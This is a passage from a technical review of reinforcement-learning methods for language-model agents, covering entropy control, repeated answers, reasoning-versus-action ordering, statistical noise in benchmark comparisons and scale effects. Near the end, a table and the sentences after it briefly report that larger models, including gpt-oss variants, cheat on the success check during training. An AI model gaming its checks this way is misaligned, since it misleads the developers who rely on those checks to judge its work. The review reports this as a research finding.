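Filtering also helps little when all prompts have similar variance. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. The ratio was 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban setups where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setup with GRPO where filtering lowered success by 5 points. The check takes little compute, but three cases are too few to set a threshold.

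### Does dependence on the prompt predict success?

Across runs with different filters, KL penalties and entropy bonuses, the best mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Wang and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the better monitor and that entropy tends to move in the opposite direction from success. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second reads too much into correlations that are close to zero.

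A correlation of +0.39 is moderate, and the choice of runs may have inflated it. Some runs filter more strongly than others, and filtering tends to raise both success and the estimate, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

Individual runs also depart from the pattern. In one set of Sokoban tests, Wang and colleagues varied the filter and measured retrieval accuracy at each run's best point:

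| Groups kept | Best success | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Highest variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | 84% |
| Variance at least 20% of the largest | 45% | 36% |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% |

Retrieval accuracy was lowest in the most successful run and highest in the least successful. In the last row, the agent may have copied out the puzzle in its reasoning, which would make the reasoning easy to match to its prompt without helping the agent choose a move. In the third row, the agent may have learned moves that no longer needed much explanation. When the estimate falls, it is worth reading some of the agent's reasoning, because the fall alone is a poor reason to stop a run.

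### Repeating an answer that has already failed

An agent's reasoning can also stop depending on its own history, which is part of its situation. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to solve problems in a single attempt, asking them to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where the researchers' own single-turn model failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times.

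They also compared published models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning. The share of distinct answers fell in every case:

| Model and training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 7B, PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 32B, DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |

Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by response length. The models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't show which algorithm causes the most repetition.

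Liu and colleagues trace the repetition to low entropy. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, two independent answers are the same with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2\ \ge\ e^{-H(q)}$$

so lower entropy forces more repetition. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time repeats itself with probability $0.81+0.01=0.82$.

But this calculation assumes that each answer is drawn independently, so a failed answer has no effect on the next one. A model that conditions on the history could put nearly all its probability on a different answer each turn and never repeat one. Low entropy produces these loops only when the earlier failure has little influence on the next response.

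Including retries in training reduces the problem. Liu and colleagues let the model try each problem up to five times during training and gave it the same uninformative reply after each failure. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 88.5% of mathematics problems within five tries, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 85.1% to 93.0%. Raising the limit to ten tries brought no significant further gain.

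They also subtract $\lambda(1-E/T)$ from the reward, where $E$ is the number of distinct answers in $T$ tries. Five tries with two distinct answers reduce the reward by $0.6\lambda$. During training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%. A penalty for repeated observations, which works in ALFWorld, would not help here because every wrong answer gets the same reply.

Some of the gains on other tests may come from eliminating wrong answers. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.8% to 85.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Even an agent that knows nothing about the subject will find the right option by its fourth try if it never repeats an answer. The improvement on mathematics is more informative, since a model can't try every possible number in five tries.

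### Does it help to hold entropy steady?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *EPO* that when a multi-turn agent was trained with ordinary PPO, entropy in one run swung up and down while the reward stagnated. Much of the work on single-turn training instead treats falling entropy as the danger and adds a bonus to keep it up.

They first tried a stronger entropy bonus on early turns, where an agent should explore, and a weaker one on later turns. The entropy curves for early and late turns were nearly the same as with an equal bonus on every turn. The same model weights generate every turn, so encouraging variety on turn 2 also changes turn 20.

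Their method, EPO, tries to limit changes over the course of training. It keeps the ordinary entropy bonus and records the average entropy of every past training step. If $\bar H$ is the mean of that record, a token with entropy $H$ incurs the penalty

$$\max(0,\ \kappa_l\bar H-H)+\max(0,\ H-\kappa_r\bar H)$$

The penalty is zero when a token's entropy is between the two limits. For example, if the past average is 0.5 and the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times that average, tokens with entropy from 0.4 to 0.6 have no penalty. A token with entropy 0.1 or 0.9 has a penalty of 0.3. The penalty's weight starts at twice its basic value and decreases during training.

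Applying this penalty to single tokens has a drawback. Entropy should be close to zero where only one continuation is correct, as in the middle of an action tag, and much higher where the agent chooses a destination. Unless the lower limit is very small, the penalty pushes the model to be less certain about its tags, even though the agent has to keep its output readable.

Xu and colleagues tested EPO on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The table shows their two measures of success for familiar tasks.

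| | First measure, without EPO | With EPO | Second measure, without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 64.6 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 96.8 |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 93.8 | 95.8 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 95.8 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 87.5 | 91.7 | 63.3 | 75.8 |

The headline improvement of 152% is the rise from 38.4 to 96.8. It reflects the weakness of that PPO run as much as the effect of EPO, because GRPO without any of the new terms already scored 81.6 on the same tasks. GRPO's gain on ALFWorld is smaller, at 12.5 points, but starts from a more ordinary baseline. The fall from 95.8 to 85.4 may be partly chance. All the values on the first measure are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 test episodes, so the drop would be five episodes.

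Entropy control can evidently stabilize an unstable run, but it doesn't address template collapse, because an agent that writes the same two texts in every situation can still have steady entropy. In *RAGEN-2*, adjusting the strength of the entropy bonus or the KL penalty mostly changed entropy and seldom made the reasoning depend more on the situation.

### Acting first and reasoning afterwards

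An agent's reasoning affects the environment only through its actions, so variety in the reasoning alone doesn't help it explore. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, measured the entropy of the action tokens separately and found that, on ALFWorld, it was lower when the agent reasoned first than when it acted immediately. They call this *exploration contraction* and argue that reasoning commits the agent to an action too soon.

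Low action entropy after reasoning doesn't quite establish that the agent explores less. It may only mean that the agent follows its own plan, which is usually desirable. Suppose an agent at the fridge writes half the time that it should open the fridge and half the time that it should try the microwave, then does what it wrote. Given the reasoning, the action has zero entropy, yet the agent tries both actions equally often across attempts. Showing that exploration has shrunk would require counting the different actions taken from the same state over many attempts.

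Their success rates give better grounds for concern:

| ALFWorld success | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.5B | 39.7% | 19.9% |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO, 1.5B | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| GRPO, 7B | 77.6% | 86.8% |
| PPO, 7B | 80.4% | 82.3% |

Reasoning doubled the success of a model trained by imitation, but it was associated with lower success in both GRPO comparisons. Those comparisons may be unreliable, because the figures with reasoning for GRPO, and for PPO with the larger model, match Feng and colleagues' earlier results to the decimal. If Zhang and Zhang took them from that paper, the results with and without reasoning come from different sets of runs.

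Their remedy, ActRe, has two stages. In the first, the agent writes its action before its reasoning, so the reasoning can only justify the action, not influence it. The program also samples the important words of the action more randomly. In the second stage, the agent goes back to writing its reasoning first, and training continues.

| Success | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
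|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 78% | 57% | 65% |
| More random sampling throughout | 75% | 80% | 56% | 63% |
| Entropy bonus | 78% | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| ActRe | 83% | 86% | 64% | 69% |

ActRe outperformed both general methods of adding variety. When Zhang and Zhang removed one part at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, ALFWorld success fell to 73% without the first stage, 78% without the second and 81% without the extra randomness in the actions. Making all the text more random was less effective, which fits their view that the agent needs varied actions more than varied text.

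The paper doesn't compare ActRe with an agent that never reasons. With GRPO, that agent reached 83.6% and 86.8% on ALFWorld, slightly above ActRe at both model sizes. On WebShop, it reached 72.9% with the larger model, compared with ActRe's 69%, while ActRe was ahead by about one point with the smaller model. ActRe therefore seems to remove most of the disadvantage of reasoning during training, but the reasoning it preserves adds little to success on these tasks.

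## Do the findings hold across reruns, larger models and longer tasks?

ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B is the best check on whether results repeat, because several research groups have used the same methods to train that model there. The table compares the success rates that Feng and colleagues published with those from later retraining.

| Method | Feng and colleagues | Fan and Liu | Dupty and colleagues |
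|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 75.8% | not retrained |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 85.5% | 89.1% in familiar rooms, 82.8% in new ones |

GiGPO, which extends GRPO by comparing single steps, kept its lead in Fan and Liu's rerun, but the lead shrank from 13.9 points to 9.7. Each method's overall scores were also close to the original ones.

The scores for individual task types agree much less. On the simplest type, finding an object and putting it somewhere, GiGPO succeeded 94.4% of the time in the original paper and 73.9% in the rerun. The gap may come from a labelling error. Fan and Liu copy the same PPO scores from earlier work as Dupty and colleagues do, but the two papers put them under different headings. For example, 40.5% is the score for cleaning tasks in one table and for examining an object under a lamp in the other. At least one table must be wrong, so only the overall averages are safe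 to compare.

### How much of a gain could be chance?

Dupty and colleagues tested each agent on 128 episodes. For an agent with a success rate of 89%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.89\times0.11}{128}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. An agent that scores 89.1% could easily have a true success rate of 84% or 94%, a range that includes both of the other GiGPO scores for familiar rooms. Even the drop from 89.1% to 82.8% in new rooms is only about one and a half standard errors.

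The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the 128 episodes covered only 91 different games in familiar rooms and 74 in new ones. If repeated attempts at a game always ended the same way, the standard error in familiar rooms would be at least 3.3 points. After 100 training steps, the PPO agent without a penalty for repeated observations scored 45% in one evaluation and 39.1% in another.

The next table applies the same reasoning to several published gains, using each paper's spread between runs or its number of test episodes. HGPO and ProGPO are the two variants of GiGPO that also compare histories.

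| Comparison on ALFWorld | Gain in points | Standard error | What the error covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO over GRPO, Feng and colleagues | 13.9 | 2.3 | Training runs |
| GiGPO over GRPO, Fan and Liu | 9.7 | 0.9 | Validation seeds |
| Repeat penalty over GiGPO, new rooms | 11.7 | 3.9 | Test episodes |
| Repeat penalty over GiGPO, familiar rooms | 6.2 | 3.3 | Test episodes |
| ProGPO over HGPO, 1.5B | 2.3 | 1.0 | Validation seeds |
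| ProGPO over GiGPO, 3B | 1.5 | 3.0 | Test episodes |

The first three gains are clearly larger than the noise. The fourth is borderline, although both agents played the same games, which usually makes a comparison less noisy than estimated here.

The standard error may understate the uncertainty in ProGPO's lead over HGPO. If the validation seeds all tested the same trained model, it doesn't include variation between training runs. In Feng and colleagues' results, GiGPO's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across training runs. With that much variation, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about the size of ProGPO's lead.

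The results with a 3-billion-parameter model warrant the same caution. Fan and Liu report success rates of 94.5% for ProGPO, 93.0% for GiGPO and 89.1% for HGPO. These rates match 121, 119 and 114 successes in 128 episodes, so ProGPO's lead over GiGPO may be only two episodes. HGPO, which was ahead of GiGPO with the smaller model, was behind it with this one.

Measuring a two-point gain reliably would take far more testing than is usual. At 89% success, each agent would have to play about 2,000 independent episodes to bring the standard error of the difference between two agents down to one point. ALFWorld has only 140 test tasks in familiar rooms, and repeating them can't remove the uncertainty from having so few tasks. Testing one model more often also can't replace several training runs.

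#### Which differences in behaviour repeat?

Testing the same GiGPO and repeat-penalty agents in new rooms checks whether the smaller differences in their behaviour also appear there.

| | Familiar, GiGPO | Familiar, penalty | New, GiGPO | New, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated observations | 16.7% | 8.7% | 20.8% | 9.4% |
| Preconditions met | 98.0% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Next action valid after a violation | 88.9% | 92.5% | 78.1% | 64.6% |

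The penalised agent repeats about half as many observations as the other agent in both sets of rooms. The other two differences reverse between the sets, so neither is good evidence that one agent understands preconditions better or recovers from violations more reliably.

### When papers set different tasks

Papers that use the same benchmark may still test different things. Fan and Liu allow 30 turns in WebShop, while Feng and colleagues and Dupty and colleagues allow 15. The difference may matter little, since GiGPO's shopping episodes averaged only 5.5 turns in Dupty and colleagues' tests. Listing the available commands in the prompt or starting training from demonstrations can matter much more.

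Fan and Liu trained for 160 steps, about half as long as Dupty and colleagues. They retrained GRPO, GiGPO and HGPO but copied the results for PPO and RLOO. Dupty and colleagues copied every baseline in their main table. Some of the gap between a new method and a copied baseline can come from the new paper's software, tuning or longer training.

Tuning hyperparameters can raise success more than switching to a new algorithm. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's PPO tests on small TextWorld quests, a larger KL penalty raised success from 43% to 78%, and doubling the policy and critic learning rates then raised it to 90%. This 47-point rise is far larger than any gain in the ALFWorld table above, though these are early results on 100 test games.

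A convincing comparison would therefore retrain every method in the same code, tune each with similar effort, and report several training runs. Fan and Liu retrained their main baselines in the same code, so their ranking is more useful than one assembled from published scores.

### Why comparisons with general models date quickly

Many papers also compare a small trained agent with a much larger model that received only a prompt. Fan and Liu reprint ALFWorld success rates of 48.0% for GPT-4o and 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as do Dupty and colleagues. These figures show that a small model trained on a task can beat an older general model that was only prompted, but they can't show whether it would still beat a current one.

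General models can improve a great deal between versions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a success rate of 74.2% on the programming benchmark Deep-SWE, compared with 54.4% for the model's predecessor. Users can also choose how much the new model reasons, so a single version can have several scores.

The turn limit also affects results. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop tasks, the general model Kimi K2.6 was allowed up to 300 steps per run. It had completed 17.0% of tasks by step 25, 34.3% by step 100 and 35.7% by step 181. The model might have worked differently if it had known that it had only 25 steps, but a comparison at step 25 would clearly greatly understate what it can do.

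### Does training on easy tasks help with harder ones?

If skills carried over well from short tasks to long ones, researchers could train agents cheaply and expect the results to hold on real work. To test this, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one kind of TextWorld game and tested it on others. Games in the first three test columns take four commands to solve, while those in the last column take eight.

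| Trained on | 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8 rooms, 3 objects | 8 rooms, 12 objects | 4 rooms, 6 objects, longer solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 40% | 51% | 27% | 12% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 50% | 68% | 51% | 21% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 54% | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| The same games as in the test | 54% | 68% | 51% | 59% |

Training carried over well to games with more rooms or objects, but much less to games with longer solutions. Training in eight rooms with three objects worked as well as direct training on the largest four-command games, but on the eight-command games it gave only 21% success, compared with 59% for direct training. The paper concludes that agents learn reusable skills, which is true of exploring and handling objects, but the last column shows that an agent trained on short tasks may not manage long ones.

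Training by trial and error without demonstrations may explain part of the difficulty. In the experiment on dividing a training budget, training a model to imitate 100 perfect solutions to the smallest games gave 55% success on the eight-command games. Models can therefore learn skills from short games that help in longer ones, but models trained with PPO alone did not learn most of them.

The evidence from programming is weaker. On SWE-Gym, Wang and Ammanabrolu used test-suite size to sort tasks by difficulty and trained Qwen3-8B on the easiest third. Its score, the share of tests passed, rose by 4.8 points on medium tasks and 3.6 on hard ones. Training directly on medium tasks raised the medium score by about as much (4.7 points), but training on hard tasks raised the hard score by more than twice as much (8.8 points). However, there were only 25 test tasks, so a single task can change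 the score by up to 4 points.

Variety in the training tasks may help as much as difficulty. In ALFWorld, agents trained only on moving objects from place to place succeeded on 63% of new tasks of that kind. Agents trained on the same total amount of data from four other kinds of task succeeded on 82% of those object-moving tasks, a gap of about three standard errors. Agents trained on all six kinds succeeded on 76%, but the drop from 82% is small enough to be due to chance.

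*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* used only fairly easy tasks with short trajectories for reinforcement learning, because these made training more stable and produced larger gains than hard or long tasks did. The finished model still solved 63.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 44.1% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. But it had already learned from recorded agent trajectories in contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning on short tasks may be enough to improve an agent that has already learned to handle long ones, but the TextWorld results suggest it is a poor way to teach this from scratch.

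### Does a larger model avoid the failures?

Wang and Ammanabrolu trained two sizes of model on the eight-command TextWorld games, which makes it possible to see some effects of size directly.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% |

RLOO and GRPO failed completely with the smaller model but improved the larger one. The larger model also started with a much higher success rate, so this result doesn't establish that larger models are more stable. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures, compared with about 7% at 28%.

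A larger model has the same problem when its task is hard enough. Qwen3-8B started at 4% on SWE-Gym and hardly improved when it was rewarded only for passing every test. Improvement may therefore depend on how often the model succeeds before training, with size mattering mainly because it raises that rate. The starting rate can't explain everything, since PPO reached 59% from the same 1%.

#### The ranking of methods changes with the task

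GiGPO's advantage in household games does not reliably extend to other kinds of task either. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on four of them and counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded within the full turn limit.

| | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 78.0% | 71.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 66.5% | 58.7% | 64.8% |
| BFCL tool calls | 45.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
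| Database queries | 49.4% | 45.6% | 45.0% |

GiGPO scored lower than GRPO on all four benchmarks, but with the 4-billion-parameter model it scored higher on FrozenLake and BFCL and slightly lower on the other two. The measure favours varied attempts, so a method could score lower and still succeed more often when given only one attempt.

One likely reason is that programs and database queries seldom repeat exactly, which leaves GiGPO few steps to compare. Even with ProGPO's second source of credit, 22.3% of WebShop steps and 33.1% of ALFWorld steps had no step-level signal. But rare repetition doesn't explain the FrozenLake result well, because players there often return to the same squares.

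Using a stronger model to judge each step may not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge and concluded that even a strong judge could not give consistently good rewards for individual steps, particularly tool calls.

The finding about short turn limits is more general. The trained model's lead also shrank or disappeared in tests with a vision-language model, a model built on Llama, and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. These results are useful because many studies of agents use only Qwen models, whose original training could produce patterns that other model families don't share.

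### How developers train on longer tasks

Several recent systems for long tasks have gone back to PPO with a critic. Wolfe writes in *Agentic RL* that the developers of GLM-5.2 did this because of *context compaction*, which means shortening a history that has become too long for the model to read. Compaction splits one trajectory into several pieces for training, and attempts at the same task can produce different numbers of pieces.

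Under GRPO, this can give long failures extra weight, as splitting episodes into turns does. If each failure becomes four pieces and each success stays whole, the failures count four times as much. With a critic, the program can learn from each attempt separately, and a failure the critic predicted gets only a small negative advantage.

*CompactionRL* (2026) compared PPO with a critic to a GRPO-based method on GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. PPO scored 4.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Standard deviations between evaluations were around two points, so the gains are probably larger than test noise. This is the most direct evidence that a critic helps a large model on long tasks, but the comparison covered only one way of adapting GRPO to compaction.

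*Occamy-1.0* (2026) used a similar method to train a 35-billion-parameter model on real tool-use tasks. The agent had a context limit of 128,000 tokens, and compaction reduced a full history to about 45% of that limit. Compaction shortens what the agent has to read, unlike a length penalty, which discourages long responses.

The method also adjusts how far credit travels back through a trajectory. For a trajectory with $L$ trained tokens, it sets

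$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{1.5L}$$

Without other discounting, about $(1-\frac{1}{1.5L})^L\approx e^{-2/3}\approx 0.51$ of the credit from the last token reaches the first, whatever the length. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, less than 1% would remain after 100 tokens. Turn-PPO addresses the same problem by counting turns instead of tokens.

Some of Occamy's settings differ from the advice in small studies. It used no KL penalty, although a stronger one helped Wang and Ammanabrolu's small PPO agents. The critic's learning rate was only 1.5 times the policy's, compared with five to ten times in Turn-PPO, but the critic also trained alone first and then received two updates for every policy update. Because these settings were used together, they don't show that a KL penalty is unnecessary for large models in general.

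#### What happens to invalid tool calls?

Penalising every failed call may be unnecessary when the environment returns a useful error message. Wolfe describes an experiment called ToRL, in which models learned to solve mathematics problems by writing code. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for code that would not run did not improve results. When code failed, the program returned the last line of the error message, and the share of code that ran successfully rose during training even without the penalty.

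This differs from *ARLArena*, where a format penalty raised GRPO's success on ALFWorld by about 7 points, but the settings are quite different. A Python error message usually shows what went wrong, while ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" does not. Most ToRL experiments also allowed only one piece of code per problem, so the agent could not repeat the same mistake for 50 turns.

Besides penalising recurring action errors, *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* addressed bad turns before reinforcement learning by keeping failed calls in the recorded trajectories but leaving those turns out of the imitation loss. The model could then learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. During the later agent training, the reward fluctuated but generally rose.

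### Which failures have appeared in larger models?

The evidence is much better for some failures than for others.

| Failure | Models in which experiments have shown it |
|---|---|
| Cheating on the success check | Several larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b |
| Reward falling because the sampler and trainer disagree | Mathematics models, including one with 30 billion parameters |
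| Less varied answers after single-turn training | 0.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| Losing an advantage under short turn limits | 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Multi-turn training collapsing into malformed output | 3 to 7 billion parameters |
| Reasoning that no longer depends on the situation | Up to 7 billion parameters |
| Reasoning shrinking during agent training | Mostly 0.5 to 4 billion parameters |
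| Long loops of invalid commands after training | 1.5 billion parameters |

The first three are problems at both scales. Training a larger model still rewards exploiting a faulty check, and the larger model may be better at finding the fault. Rounding differences between two programs also remain, and can be worse in the mixture-of-experts designs common among large models.

The last four could be less common in larger models. Dupty and colleagues suggest this about invalid and repeated actions, since a larger model usually starts with better behavior. But loops could have causes other than small size. Before reinforcement learning, the Nanbeige model still produced repetitive reasoning and malformed output, despite training on 28 trillion tokens of text and a large set of agent trajectories. Training with a reward model that discouraged these faults cut the share of malformed or overlong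 responses from 17% to 2% on a test of long documents. On PinchBench-V2, the share first rose from 5.4% to 8.2%, then fell to 2.7%.

To test whether model size prevents the remaining failures, researchers could train each model on tasks chosen so that all models start with the same success rate, then compare how reasoning, invalid actions and success change over runs of the same length. Training a larger model on ALFWorld would not settle the question, because the task might be too easy for it.
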